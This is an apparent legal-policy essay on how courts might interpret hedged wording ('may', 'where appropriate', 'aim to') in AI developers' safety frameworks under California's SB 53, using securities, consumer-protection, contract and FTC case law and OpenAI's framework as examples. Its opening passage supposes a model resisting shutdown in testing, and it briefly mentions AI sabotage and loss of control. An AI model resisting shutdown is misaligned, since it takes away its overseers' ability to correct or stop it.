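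But investors read risk warnings to learn what could go wrong at a particular company, so they have some reason to infer that it hasn't gone wrong yet. Nobody draws that inference from "smoking may cause cancer". Similarly, many of the "may" sentences in frameworks describe a general type of risk rather than the developer's own record. The rule from the two cases fits best when a developer writes about its own models. If a framework says "our models may resist being shut down" after one has done so in testing, but doesn't mention that incident, readers will probably conclude that the danger is still theoretical.

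In the latest round of the Facebook case, the company argued that it made no sense to accuse it of deceiving the public through warnings "buried in a voluminous SEC filing drafted by lawyers". The Northern District of California rejected this argument in *In re Facebook, Inc. Securities Litigation* (2026), because such filings exist to inform the market. A framework is also a long document that lawyers help to write, and SB 53 requires developers to publish one to inform the public. A developer is therefore unlikely to succeed by arguing that nobody would use a framework to mislead people.

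A developer can fix the problem easily. Morrison Foerster's *De-Risking Your Risk Disclosures* advises companies to write that a risk "has occurred and may occur in the future". It also suggests a general warning that mentioning a risk doesn't imply it hasn't already happened. The first suggestion is much better because a general warning doesn't identify which risks have come true, and after *POM Wonderful* a developer shouldn't rely on a qualifier that leaves out the important fact.

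### The "may" sentences in OpenAI's framework

OpenAI uses "may" in all three senses. Whether any of these sentences misleads depends on what the company does, so the table describes conduct that could make each one misleading. It does not imply that OpenAI behaves this way.

| OpenAI's wording | Meaning of "may" | Conduct that would make it vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| "the model may be approved for continued development and internal use" | Permission | Using models internally when their risk exceeds acceptable levels |
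| "Such risks may emerge from misalignment with human intent or values" | Possibility | Probably none, because the sentence explains a type of risk |
| "Our risk assessment process may take place throughout a model's lifecycle" | Reserved choice | Never assessing models after deployment |
| "provisioning of access may be monitored and logged" | Reserved choice | Not logging who receives access |
| "we may also conduct a retrospective if needed" | Reserved choice | Never conducting one, even after serious incidents |
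| "we may from time to time conduct lighter-touch model evaluations" | Reserved choice | Having no process for conducting them |
| "We may solicit and obtain input from external experts in relevant domains" | Reserved choice | Never or almost never consulting any |

OpenAI writes that a model may be approved for internal use where the remaining risk "falls within acceptable levels". Most readers would conclude that a riskier model may not be approved, but a literal reader would object that allowing something under one condition doesn't forbid it under others. For deployment, OpenAI removes the doubt by saying that a model whose risk is too high "is not deployed unless" further safeguards sufficiently reduce that risk. It has no equally firm sentence about internal use. If OpenAI's staff used a model whose risk exceeded acceptable levels, they could therefore be violating the sentence under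 the net-impression reading but not under the literal one.

The sentence about logging is the easiest to challenge as misleading. It appears in a table of security measures that OpenAI introduces with the words "We implement appropriate security mitigations", followed by a list of "such mitigations". That introduction presents everything in the table as already in practice. An entry that "may" be in use doesn't fit, and many readers would pass over the word. If OpenAI never logged who received access, it would have listed a safeguard that it didn't have. OpenAI could reply that the same table describes "detailed logging" for the model weights without any hedge, so a careful reader would notice the difference. But that reply depends on readers comparing two rows of a table and noticing a single missing word, which a lawyer is more likely to do than an ordinary member of the public.

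The section on outside experts is easier to defend because OpenAI hedges it consistently, using "may" in all three sentences. Elsewhere, OpenAI writes in the present tense that when it analyzes whether a model has reached a risk threshold, "we also take into account additional evidence", and its examples include expert consultations and third-party evaluations. Together, these passages suggest that outsiders take part fairly often. If OpenAI consulted them for most of its major models, the section would almost certainly survive a challenge. If it had decided never to consult them, the section would probably be misleading, because "may" would present a settled matter as open. Facebook's warning did much the same when it used "could" for something the company knew had happened, though the judges in the Alphabet and Facebook cases didn't have to decide whether a company also misleads by writing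 "may" about something it knows won't happen.

A court's decision would be harder to predict if OpenAI consulted outsiders about one major model in ten. "May" accurately describes something that happens occasionally. The Attorney General would need evidence that readers expected more frequent consultation, and the use of "may" in every sentence of the section would count against that claim.

The sentence about the model's lifecycle resembles the hotel's notice about breakfast. Read alone, it might mean that OpenAI chooses whether to assess a model at all. But OpenAI also writes that before deployment, covered models "undergo a suite of scalable evaluations", so the choice seems to be about when to make further assessments. A literal reader who considers the whole document would reach the same conclusion. The sentence would not be misleading if OpenAI ran those evaluations and did at least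 some work after release.

The sentences about retrospectives and lighter-touch evaluations would probably not mislead readers either. No surrounding detail suggests that either is a regular practice, and readers are more likely to rely on OpenAI's firmer statements nearby. For example, OpenAI says it will decide every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models.

### Why courts excuse many aspirations

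Rhode Island's complaint against Alphabet also covered what Google's executives said while they were allegedly hiding the bug. Chief executive Sundar Pichai praised the company's "very robust and strong privacy program". Another executive wrote to a senator that Google was "committed to protecting our users' data".

The Ninth Circuit revived the claims about the quarterly reports but rejected the claims about these statements, which it called "vague and generalized corporate commitments, aspirations, or puffery". Such a statement can support a claim only if it gives a "concrete description of the past and present" that misled investors about the real state of affairs. A court can check "no material changes" against events much more easily than it can measure how committed a company is.

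The court relied partly on its 2017 decision in *Retail Wholesale v. Hewlett-Packard*, a case about a corporate code of conduct, for the rule that "transparently aspirational" statements are generally not actionable. *Singh v. Cigna* (2019), from the federal appeals court in New York, also excused general statements of this kind. The rule makes sense for a code of conduct, which sets out how employees should behave when everyone knows that some of them won't. If each lapse made the code fraudulent, companies would stop writing codes or empty them of content.

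Developers can make a similar argument about frameworks, and it is a good one for the general sentences that usually open them. It is weaker for the rest of the document, because thresholds, procedures and descriptions of current practice are much closer to the concrete statements that the Ninth Circuit distinguished from aspirations. SB 53 also requires the developer to follow its framework, so readers have more reason to take it as an account of what the company does.

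The Ninth Circuit also excuses corporate optimism because investors, including most amateurs, know how to discount it. Members of the public who read about AI safety may be less used to doing so, and consumer law protects them even if they are trusting. That difference helps explain why Coca-Cola did worse than Google.

### Coca-Cola's "World Without Waste"

Coca-Cola has described itself as committed to "creating a World Without Waste" and has published goals for making its packaging recyclable. The environmental group Earth Island Institute sued it in Washington, D.C., under the city's consumer-protection statute. The group argued that these statements made Coca-Cola look sustainable when it was producing plastic on an enormous scale. Earth Island claimed that making every bottle recyclable would do little about the pollution because recycling rates are so low.

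The trial judge dismissed the case, finding the statements "aspirational, limited, and vague" even when taken together, according to Jones Day's *D.C. Appellate Court Revives Case Against Coca-Cola, Placing "Sustainability" Claims Under Scrutiny* (2024). In a passage quoted in Frankfurt Kurnit's *Coca-Cola Must Once Again Face Sustainable Lawsuit*, he also wrote that courts can't be expected to determine whether a company is "actually committed" to a world without waste.

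In *Earth Island Institute v. The Coca-Cola Company* (2024), the D.C. Court of Appeals reversed the dismissal of a greenwashing suit over aspirational claims. The court reasoned, in a passage quoted in Kelley Drye's *DC Court of Appeals Revives Greenwashing Suit Over Aspirational Claims*, that reasonable consumers may infer from an aspiration that the company has begun or planned work with at least "the potential of fulfilling those aspirations". If Coca-Cola's steps couldn't achieve its goal, its statements could mislead people about what it was doing at the time.

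This also answers the trial judge's doubt. A court can assess whether a company is pursuing a goal without judging its sincerity, by checking whether anyone is responsible for the work, how much money the company has set aside, and whether the plan could succeed. Even a literal reader should accept part of this, because "We aim to test every model" is false if the company has no such aim. The D.C. court went further, because a company can sincerely want something and still do nothing that could achieve it.

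The decision has limited reach because it interprets a local statute, isn't binding in California, and only allowed the case to continue. But California's test also covers true statements that are likely to deceive, so a California court could easily adopt the reasoning. New York's Attorney General also sued a company over a distant goal, the meat producer JBS's claims about reaching net-zero emissions. The 2025 settlement sets no precedent, but developers can expect other attorneys general to know about the case.

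### What makes an aspiration risky

Specific goals are riskier than vague ones, but neither specificity nor repetition explains why the case against Coca-Cola continued and the claims about Google's commitments did not. "A World Without Waste" is hardly more precise than "protecting our users' data". Google's executives repeatedly praised its privacy practices, and the Ninth Circuit still found nothing to support a claim. Repetition probably matters more in consumer law, where courts consider what all the statements convey together.

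The better explanation is that the two courts asked different questions. The Ninth Circuit asked whether the words described any concrete fact, while the D.C. court asked what consumers would assume the company was doing to reach its goal and whether that assumption was true. Under the D.C. court's approach, the most important considerations are whether the company has a workable plan and whether it is acting against its stated aim.

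Suppose two developers write "we aim to publish our safety test results within 30 days of each release", and both have missed that deadline for their last four models. The first has hired three people to write the reports and cut the delay from 90 days to 40. The second has given nobody the job, and its head of safety has told staff that the reports can wait until someone asks for them.

On a literal reading, neither developer has promised to meet the deadline, though the second may not have the aim it claims. Under the D.C. court's reasoning, the first developer is fairly safe because it is taking steps that could work. The second developer isn't safe, because a reader would assume from the sentence that it was at least trying. The second developer would have a better chance under the Ninth Circuit's rule for investors, but even there a 30-day target is more concrete than a general commitment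 to safety.

The first developer could still mislead readers by adding the wrong hedge. If it wrote "we may occasionally miss this deadline", it would be describing something that had happened every time as an occasional possibility. It would be safer to write "we have missed this deadline for our last four models and are working to meet it".

### The commitments in OpenAI's framework

OpenAI states most of its aspirations as commitments. On the first page it writes that it is "committed to safely developing and deploying highly capable AI models". The Ninth Circuit would almost certainly treat this as puffery if an investor sued over it. Under the D.C. court's approach, a plaintiff would have to show that OpenAI wasn't taking steps that could make its models safe, and the rest of the framework describes many such steps. The claim would fail unless those descriptions were largely untrue,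 and then the plaintiff would have a stronger claim over the descriptions themselves.

"We build for safety at every step", from the same page, sounds more like a description of current practice. It is still too vague to test, because nobody can point to a step and show that OpenAI didn't "build for safety" there. It matters because a reader who has just seen it is more likely to assume that risk assessment does take place throughout a model's lifecycle, despite the "may" a few pages later.

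A third commitment is easier to break. OpenAI "commits to ensuring" that its framework is "state-of-the-art" and reflects the company's current internal rules. "State-of-the-art" is mostly a boast, but anyone with access to the internal rules can check whether the framework matches them. "Commits to ensuring" is also stronger than "aims to" because it promises a result, not just an effort.

OpenAI would have a good defense if its published text lagged briefly behind a change, because it also says it will publish material updates within 30 days of making them. That defense would be much weaker if OpenAI had replaced a testing procedure in March and were still publishing the old one in December.

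## What does "where appropriate" commit a developer to?

A developer that writes "we consult outside experts where appropriate" promises more than one that writes "we may consult outside experts", because it commits itself to consulting them whenever that is appropriate. But it doesn't say who decides when consultation is appropriate, or by what standard.

"Appropriate" can also describe how much a developer does. In "we use appropriate safeguards", the developer promises safeguards for every model but leaves open how strong they must be. Both uses raise the question of how far outsiders can review the developer's judgment.

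### Whose judgment counts?

Suppose a framework contains the sentence "outside biologists test our models where appropriate", and the developer releases a model that no biologist has tested. A court could read the sentence in three ways:

- The developer's judgment is final. If it decided that the test wasn't appropriate, nobody can review that decision.
- The judgment must be honest and have a basis. Somebody must have considered the question before the release, with relevant information, and believed the answer.
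- The judgment must be objectively reasonable. A sincere decision to skip the test still breaks the commitment if no competent developer with the same information would have made it.

A literal reader would treat the developer's judgment of what is appropriate as final, because the sentence sets no limit on it. A reader concerned with net impression could conclude that the judgment must be honest, or that it must also be reasonable, depending on what the rest of the document leads people to expect.

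### Warner's two contracts

California courts have mostly dealt with decisions left to one party's judgment in contract cases. The Supreme Court of California set out the general rule in *Carma Developers v. Marathon Development California* (1992). A party with discretionary power over the other side's interests must exercise it in good faith, but courts won't use that duty to forbid something the contract expressly permits. The landlord in *Carma* won because the lease allowed it to end the tenancy when the tenant tried to sublet, and to keep the profit from a higher rent.

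Two later decisions about the entertainment company Warner fall on opposite sides of that rule. In *Third Story Music, Inc. v. Waits*, Justice Epstein (1995) considered a contract that let Warner market the singer Tom Waits's early recordings or, "at our election", refrain. An affiliate of the company that had sold Warner the rights wanted to put four of the songs on an album. Warner had no objection of its own but wouldn't finalize the license without Waits's approval, which he refused to give. Epstein ruled for Warner, reasoning that a court could add a duty of good faith to such an express choice only if the contract would otherwise be unenforceable. This contract was enforceable because Warner had guaranteed a minimum payment.

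Justice Klein ruled against the studio in *Locke v. Warner Bros., Inc* (1997). In 1990 the actor and director Sondra Locke settled a lawsuit against Clint Eastwood, her former partner, and signed a three-year deal with Warner. She had to offer Warner each film she wanted to develop, and Warner had 30 days to approve or reject it. Locke didn't know that Eastwood had agreed to reimburse Warner if her projects came to nothing. Warner paid her the guaranteed $1.5 million but developed none of her projects. When a man who was helping her pitch them asked why, a Warner executive told him, "we're not going to work with her."

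Klein wrote that courts can't second-guess a studio's creative decisions, but that the studio's dissatisfaction with a project must be genuine. The evidence suggested that Warner might have "merely went through the motions" of considering Locke's work, so the court revived her claims for breach of contract and fraud.

"Where appropriate" is closer to Warner's task under the Locke deal than to its choice under the Waits contract. A party can refrain "at our election" without a reason, but a developer can't tell whether a test is appropriate without considering the model. A developer that wants the final say could write "at our sole discretion", and courts would treat that wording differently. In a contract dispute over the film *Sahara*, a California appeals court refused to add a duty of good faith to one side's "absolute" discretion. According to The Recorder (2011), the court noted that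 another clause in the same contract barred "unreasonably" withholding approval. The article called this line of cases illogical because courts demand good faith from anyone with discretion but won't let an implied duty change a contract's express words.

A framework isn't a contract, and the duty of good faith protects a contract's promises, not the general public. But the good-faith cases are still useful evidence of what people ordinarily mean when they leave a decision to someone's judgment.

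They might even understate what a developer owes. Klein relied on a rule for matters of "fancy, taste or judgment", such as painting a portrait or producing a play. Whether a model is dangerous enough to need a biologist's test depends much more on evidence, so a court might review that decision more closely than a studio's choice of films. The justices in *Carma* left room for closer review when they wrote that objectively unreasonable conduct can breach the duty of good faith whatever the motive.

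### An opinion implies some inquiry

Securities law supports requiring a judgment to have a basis. Omnicare, which provided pharmacy services to nursing homes, used the words "we believe" when it told investors that its contracts complied with the law. The federal government later sued Omnicare for allegedly taking kickbacks from drug manufacturers, and pension funds that had bought its shares also sued.

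The Supreme Court decided the funds' case in March 2015, and BrokeAndBroker's *BREAKING NEWS Supreme Court Vacates / Remands Omnicare Registration Statement Case* (2015) reprints much of Justice Kagan's opinion. She wrote that an honest opinion isn't a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. But it can mislead by omission, because a reasonable investor may take it to imply facts about the inquiry behind it. Investors expect opinions in a formal legal filing to have a basis, but they also expect a company to have weighed competing facts. If six senior lawyers approve a practice and one junior lawyer doubts it, the company can therefore state its opinion without mentioning the doubt. The Court sent the case back to the lower courts to apply this test.

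The closest equivalent in AI is a sentence in a transparency report, such as "we consulted outside experts where appropriate". The developer is giving its opinion that the other cases didn't call for experts, and a reader would assume that somebody had considered those cases. If nobody had, the sentence would mislead the reader even if experts would have found nothing. It probably wouldn't be misleading if the safety team had discussed whether to consult experts and one member had disagreed with the decision not to.

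*Omnicare* fits the framework itself less well, because the developer hasn't yet formed an opinion about models it hasn't built. But the framework still implies that somebody will decide when consulting experts is appropriate. Kagan also wrote that investors read an opinion together with any hedges and disclaimers around it. A developer could therefore avoid the implication by disclosing that it has no process for making that decision.

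### Promises of "appropriate" data security

The best support for the view that a judgment must also be reasonable comes from three cases in which the FTC compared a company's promises about personal data with its practice.

The drug maker Eli Lilly ran an email service that reminded people to take their medication. Its privacy policy said it had "security measures in place", including industry-standard encryption. In June 2001 an employee emailed all 669 subscribers that the service was ending and put every address in the "To" line. The FTC alleged in *In the Matter of Eli Lilly and Company* (2002) that the policy implied measures "appropriate under the circumstances", which Lilly hadn't taken. The employee had never created a program like the one that sent the email, and nobody experienced had reviewed or tested it internally. Lilly had also violated some of its own written policies. It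 settled with the FTC and then with a group of states, whose terms went further, as ClickZ's *States Settle With Eli Lilly on Data Gaffe* reported.

Microsoft advertised "powerful online security technology" for Passport, which let people sign in to many websites with one password. The FTC again interpreted the advertising as a claim of "reasonable and appropriate" measures (*In the Matter of Microsoft Corporation*, 2002). It alleged that Microsoft had failed to "implement and document" reasonable procedures for preventing and detecting intrusions and for keeping the records needed for a security audit. It didn't allege that anyone had broken in. In the FTC's (2002) announcement of the settlement, its chairman said that the agency would act "even absent known security breaches".

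A Microsoft lawyer said in an interview the company published that "we always believed" the measures were reasonable and appropriate. The FTC's complaint didn't address what Microsoft believed, which implies that an honest belief wasn't a complete defense.

Wyndham, a hotel company, used the word "appropriate" in its privacy policy, unlike the other two companies in the passages that the FTC quoted. The policy promised "commercially reasonable efforts" to maintain firewalls and "other appropriate safeguards", and warned that "guaranteed security" doesn't exist. Between April 2008 and January 2010, hackers broke into Wyndham's network three times and compromised more than 619,000 payment card accounts.

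The FTC's *First Amended Complaint for Injunctive and Other Equitable Relief* (2012) alleged that Wyndham had failed to put firewalls between its hotels' systems, its corporate network and the internet. Wyndham had let hotels store card numbers in readable text, and one hotel's system accepted "micros" as both the user name and the password. After the first break-in, Wyndham didn't check for the malware the hackers had used, and they used it again.

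Wyndham argued that its policy excluded the independently owned hotels that carried its brand. Ad Law Access' *Wyndham Hits a Wall in Challenge to FTC Data Breach Authority* (2014) reports that the trial court considered how a reasonable customer would read the policy and rejected the argument. The court let the deception claim continue but, as Perkins Coie's *Federal Court Holds That FTC May Regulate Company Data Security* points out, didn't rule on the merits. Wyndham settled in December 2015 and accepted obligations lasting 20 years, including annual security audits.

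Since all three companies settled, no court decided whether their promises were deceptive. The cases show how a regulator interprets "appropriate", but they don't set a binding rule. Data security also had clearer standards than AI safety does. Even in 2008, few experts would have defended a password identical to the user name, and the Wyndham settlement could refer to an existing industry standard for payment cards. Experts disagree much more about when a model needs review by an outside biologist. A court would readily find that a developer acted unreasonably if it skipped every test on a model its own staff considered dangerous, but would be reluctant to choose between two respectable methods.

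Developers might object that they can't know in advance what a court will consider reasonable. Wyndham objected similarly to the FTC's separate claim that its practices were unfair. The federal appeals court held that the company had fair notice that its practices could fall short, according to Justia's *Fed. Trade Comm'n v. Wyndham Worldwide Corp* (2015). This ruling answers the objection better for obvious failures than for borderline ones.

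An objective standard doesn't require perfect results, either. In May 2003, after Microsoft had settled, news broke of a flaw that let any Passport user change another user's password. The settlement required a "reasonable and appropriate" security program, so FTC staff investigated. The staff (FTC, 2004) concluded that the flaw didn't prove a violation. The flaw dated from before the order took effect, and Microsoft had since begun requiring security reviews of code changes. Microsoft had also found similar weaknesses and was already working on a fix that would have removed this one.

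### The "appropriate" clauses in OpenAI's framework

OpenAI uses "appropriate" throughout its Frontier Governance Framework. For example, it applies risk tiers "where appropriate and practicable". The table shows what the clauses on experts, safeguards and incidents would each require of OpenAI under the three readings.

| OpenAI's wording | If its judgment is final | If its judgment must be honest and have a basis | If its judgment must be reasonable |
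|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment, "where appropriate, incorporates feedback" from researchers, independent experts, industry bodies and governments | Use feedback when it chooses to | Consider whether outsiders could add something, and use their feedback if it thinks so | Get feedback when a competent developer would, such as on a threat its staff don't understand |
| Recommendations from external experts inform its justification for accepting a risk, "as available and appropriate" | Leave experts out whenever it prefers | Leave them out only if it believes they are unavailable or unnecessary | Make a sensible effort to find them when the risk is serious |
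| "OpenAI implements appropriate safety mitigations" | Use whatever safeguards it selects | Select safeguards that it believes are adequate, for reasons connected with the model | Use safeguards that are adequate for the model's known abilities |
| Incidents are "triaged, investigated, escalated, and remediated as appropriate" | Decide freely how to respond | Look into each incident before deciding | Respond in proportion to the danger |

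For expert feedback, "where appropriate" is best read as requiring an honest judgment with a basis. OpenAI lists many possible sources, from academics to the European Commission. A reader would expect it to think about whom to ask, but not to ask all of them about every model.

The clause on safeguards supports a stricter reading because OpenAI says it tailors them "to mitigate systemic risks to acceptable levels". A safeguard that plainly can't do that isn't appropriate, even if OpenAI sincerely believes in it. But OpenAI decides what level is acceptable, so a court could hold it to its own target more easily than to a stricter one.

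OpenAI also promises "appropriate safety margins" and gives an example in which it treated a model as having reached a new threshold when it couldn't rule that out. If it later started assuming in doubtful cases that models had not reached the threshold, it would have trouble calling that margin appropriate without first changing the text.

In the sentence on incidents, a literal reader could apply "as appropriate" to all four verbs rather than only to "remediated", which would let OpenAI decide not to investigate an incident at all. But OpenAI says elsewhere that its response teams "investigate and, if necessary, take action", which suggests that only the remedy is optional. The sentence on incidents also continues "according to the procedures described in" an internal response plan, so an investigator could compare OpenAI's conduct with the plan without having to decide what a reasonable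 developer would do. According to Mondaq, the FTC's chairman took that approach to data leaks in 2002, saying the agency would ask whether a company's system suited the sensitivity of the information and whether the company had followed its own procedures.

### What record would show that somebody decided?

The phrase "as appropriate" isn't deceptive in itself, since SB 53 uses it in the rule on updating frameworks. But in Public.Law's copy of the statute, the phrase qualifies only the update, and the developer must review its framework every year regardless. A developer that left its framework unchanged because nobody had reviewed it would violate the section. The legislature's wording therefore fits the view that somebody has to consider whether to act before deciding not to.

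The act doesn't generally require developers to record their decisions about what is appropriate. If they redact a published document, they must keep the unredacted information for five years, but that doesn't help if nobody wrote the decision down. OpenAI says it will document why it considers a model's risks acceptable and when that justification might stop holding. A similar note on each decision about what is appropriate would give a developer most of the evidence it needs. The note should be dated before the release and include who made the decision, what information they had and their reasons.

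Imagine that the developer with the sentence about outside biologists releases four models without using any. Its files contain something different for each:

- For the first model, the head of biosecurity wrote that it was a slightly faster version of one that biologists had tested two months earlier, and that its scores on internal tests hadn't changed.
- For the second, somebody copied that note and changed the model's name, although this model scored far higher on the internal tests.
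- For the third, a manager wrote, "We need the biologists for this one, but there's no time."
- For the fourth, the files contain nothing.

The first decision would probably meet all three readings of "where appropriate". The second fails if the developer must make an honest judgment that has a basis, because copying a note doesn't involve considering the model. It would probably also be unreasonable, given the higher scores.

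The third breaks the commitment even if the developer's judgment is final, because the manager judged the test appropriate and the company skipped it anyway. The message would be as damaging as the executive's remark in the Locke case, which is one reason a company's lawyers may be nervous about written records.

The fourth is the hardest to decide. The Attorney General would have to prove the violation, and an empty file doesn't prove that nobody thought about the question. Employees might remember a meeting, or testify that there wasn't one. The developer would probably win if its judgment is final. If the judgment must have a basis, a court could infer from the missing record that it had none, especially if the developer had kept careful notes on its other models.

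## Why do developers favour the literal reading, and how strong is their case?

A developer accused of breaking its framework would usually prefer the literal reading, because that reading protects it wherever it has hedged. But developers have rarely said in public how courts should read a hedge. Most of the arguments for the literal reading come from disputes in other industries, and each has to be adapted to a document the developer wrote itself.

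### What have developers said?

OpenAI has come closest to defending a narrow reading. Fortune (2026) reported that in February 2026 OpenAI rejected a watchdog's interpretation of its Preparedness Framework but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". OpenAI was defending only one passage, and it appealed to what it had intended, whereas a strict literalist looks only at the words.

OpenAI has relied on different arguments elsewhere. An attorney in Hawaii sued the company, claiming that its products put the state's residents at risk. According to MLex's *OpenAI defends motion to dismiss Hawaii lawsuit over safety commitments* (2025), OpenAI invoked the political question doctrine, under which courts leave certain policy disputes to the other branches of government. In June 2026, OpenAI announced a proposal for a federal framework that would build on the California, New York and Illinois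 laws. It takes no position on hedged commitments in the announcement, *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026).

Anthropic supported SB 53. In a letter that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reproduced, it told legislators that the bill would make large developers "publicly accountable for the commitments made in their frameworks". After that letter, Anthropic could hardly argue that a framework is only for information. But the letter doesn't settle whether "we aim to" makes a commitment, so it is compatible with the literal reading.

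The committee's list of opponents includes trade groups but names no developer. Three of those groups complained in a joint letter about "inherently subjective" terms in the bill's threshold for protecting whistleblowers. They wanted a bright line there because vague words might expose companies to more reports.

The claim that developers favour the literal reading is mostly a prediction about what they would argue in court. It may not hold for all of them, because a developer that makes firm commitments loses business if a competitor can reassure the same customers with a hedge. In its letter, Anthropic praised SB 53 for creating "a level playing field".

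### Can a developer lack notice of its own rule?

The government can't penalize a company for breaking a rule if the company had no way of knowing beforehand what the rule meant. The US Supreme Court applied this principle in *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2012). The Federal Communications Commission had long tolerated a single swear word on television. It changed its policy in 2004, then applied the new policy to programs that had aired earlier, including two awards shows on Fox and an ABC drama that briefly showed a woman's bare buttocks. It fined ABC and its affiliated stations about $1.24 million. The Court set aside the commission's decisions because the broadcasters had no notice of the new policy when the programs aired.

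A developer could make a similar complaint. Suppose it writes "we aim to finish outside testing before release", meaning only that it will try. The Attorney General later argues that the sentence, read with the rest of the framework, forbids any release without outside testing. SB 53 doesn't specify how to read a framework, so the developer could say it faces a $1 million penalty under a rule nobody had announced.

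One reply is that the developer wrote the rule and can reword it whenever it learns that people misunderstand it, whereas broadcasters had to guess how a commission would apply the word "indecent", which they hadn't chosen. If vagueness were a complete defense, a developer could also protect itself by writing more vaguely.

That reply is good but incomplete, because someone can know what they wrote and still not know which method a court will use to interpret it. In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), the case about the hacked hotel company, a federal appeals court explained how much notice a company is due. A company can demand a clear warning when an agency penalizes it under the agency's own interpretation of a rule. When a court interprets a civil statute about business conduct for itself, the company only needs to have been able to foresee that a court might find its conduct unlawful. Wyndham could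 foresee that, especially after hackers had broken in twice.

A suit under SB 53 would be more like the second situation, since a court would be interpreting the statute and the framework. A developer that promised to "aim" for outside testing and released three models without arranging any could foresee that a court might object, but one that arranged two weeks of testing when its critics thought four were necessary probably couldn't. Fair notice therefore rules out surprising readings of a framework, but not a reading that most of its audience shares.

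Fair notice matters more for the duty to comply than for the ban on misleading statements. The FTC published its test for deception in 1983, and California courts have asked for decades whether a statement is likely to deceive, so a company knows how a court will judge its public statements. The ban also has a good-faith exception, which the duty to comply lacks, so a developer accused of making a misleading statement has less need for the constitutional argument.

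### Hedges about science and hedges about effort

Developers also hedge because they don't know how well their methods work. In October 2026, Anthropic warned prospective investors that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). A company in that position has good reason to write "our tests may miss some dangerous abilities" in its framework. If courts treated that sentence as an evasion, the company would be better off claiming more confidence than it has and writing that its tests find dangerous abilities.

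That would be a bad result, but the net-impression test doesn't lead to it. A reader who learns that the tests may miss something has learned the fact that matters. "We may test for dangerous abilities" is different, because the science of testing doesn't prevent the developer from saying whether it runs the test.

A simple way to separate the two is to ask whether the developer could remove the hedge by making a decision. The sentences in this table are invented.

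| Hedged sentence | Could a decision remove the hedge? | More informative version |
|---|---|---|
| "Our tests may miss some dangerous abilities" | No | "In a trial, our tests missed two of the ten abilities we had hidden in a model" |
| "We may test models for sabotage" | Yes | "We test every model for sabotage", or "We don't yet test for sabotage" |
| "We aim to keep the risk of misuse low" | Partly | "We block requests for help with weapons, but can't yet measure how much this reduces the risk" |
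| "We will use the most suitable test available" | Partly | "We will test every model and publish which test we used" |

The last row is the hardest for critics of hedging to answer. A developer writing in January may not know which test will be best in November, and a promise to use a particular test could oblige it to run an obsolete one. This is a good reason to hedge about which test it will use, but it doesn't mean the developer needs to hedge about whether to test at all.

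The investor filing also makes it harder for developers to claim they can't describe uncertainty plainly. Anthropic devoted 93 of the filing's 335 pages to risks. If a developer warned its investors that its safeguards might fall behind and then described those safeguards confidently in its framework, the Attorney General could compare the two documents.

Scientific uncertainty is a good defense under the ban on misleading statements if the developer states it clearly and doesn't use it to hide a choice. It should also stop a court from treating a description of a method as a guarantee of the result under the duty to comply. A developer that ran every test it described and still missed a dangerous ability has followed its framework.

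### Would a stricter reading make frameworks thinner?

If courts hold developers to the impression that a detailed framework creates, developers may publish less detail. This is a practical worry, and developers already distinguish between documents by their legal force. Anthropic publishes a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53 and, separately, its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it calls "our voluntary safety policy". It says it keeps both because the voluntary policy sets out what it thinks best practice should be, even where that differs from what the law requires.

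The compliance framework has substance. Anthropic says it covers cyberattacks, weapons, sabotage by AI and loss of control, and that much of it grew out of practices the company had followed for years. But a company with two documents can choose which one to put an ambitious promise in. The first version of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic wrote when frameworks were still voluntary, contained a very ambitious one. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI policy research organization GovAI, says the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time.

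A strict reading of the duty to comply might lead developers to move more promises of this kind into voluntary documents. The ban on misleading statements would still apply to those promises, because it covers a developer's statements about managing catastrophic risk wherever they appear. The Unfair Competition Law would apply too if making them is a business practice. The Attorney General could also argue that a voluntary policy meets SB 53's definition of a framework, whatever the company calls it.

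The literal reading gives developers their own reason to write less informative frameworks. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that it will release an untested model in a given year, and expects a $1 million penalty if it loses in court. Suppose also that a court using the net-impression reading would rule against a hedged but detailed framework half the time. On these invented numbers, the expected penalties would be:

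| What the framework says | Literal reading | Net-impression reading |
|---|---|---|
| "We will test every model" | $100,000 a year | $100,000 a year |
| "We aim to test models where appropriate", with several pages about testing | $0 | $50,000 a year |
| "We test most models but may release one untested if we run out of time" | $0 | $0 |
| One line saying that testing varies from model to model | $0 | $0 |

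On the literal reading, the sentence with "aim to" is as legally safe as the frank admission in the third row and sounds much better, so a developer has no legal reason to be frank. The net-impression reading removes that advantage, but it doesn't give the developer a legal reason to prefer the frank admission to the single line. The worry about thinner frameworks is justified on this point.

The outcome then depends on how much detail California requires, which Singer, Ziosi and colleagues list among the choices the state still has to make in implementing the law. They also say the law aims to produce evidence about AI risks for future policy. A framework of single lines would produce very little evidence. If the state required a reasonable amount of detail, the frank sentence would become the easiest lawful option.

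The penalties may also be too small to have much effect on drafting. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group ARI, points out that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance and depends on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. If only one lapse in five came to light, the $50,000 in the table would fall to $10,000, which is trivial for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. A developer that cut its framework to a few lines would more likely be worried about its reputation or larger suits under the Unfair Competition Law.

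Anthropic expected legal accountability to encourage disclosure. In its letter supporting SB 53, it argued that without the bill, competition could lead developers to "dial back their own safety and disclosure programs". One company's letter is weak evidence of how the industry will behave, but it comes from a company that the duty binds.

More text is not always better for the public. The Assembly committee noted that the documents developers publish with their models vary widely in detail, which can create "the false impression that some foundation models are inherently safer". A developer that removed four pages about tests it rarely runs would make its framework more accurate.

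### What the legislature left to developers

Developers can also argue from the design of SB 53, which requires them to describe how they approach each subject but lets them decide what to commit to. In its letter, Anthropic praised the bill for relying on "disclosure requirements rather than the prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before. The trade groups that wanted further amendments thanked legislators for changing how much detail a framework needs.

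A developer can fairly say that legislators considered telling companies what to do and decided against it. If a court read "we aim to test our models" as an obligation to test every one, the Attorney General could use lawsuits to impose the kind of mandate the legislature rejected. This is the developers' best argument about the duty to comply, because it gives a court a reason to read a weak commitment as weak even if the wording is unambiguous.

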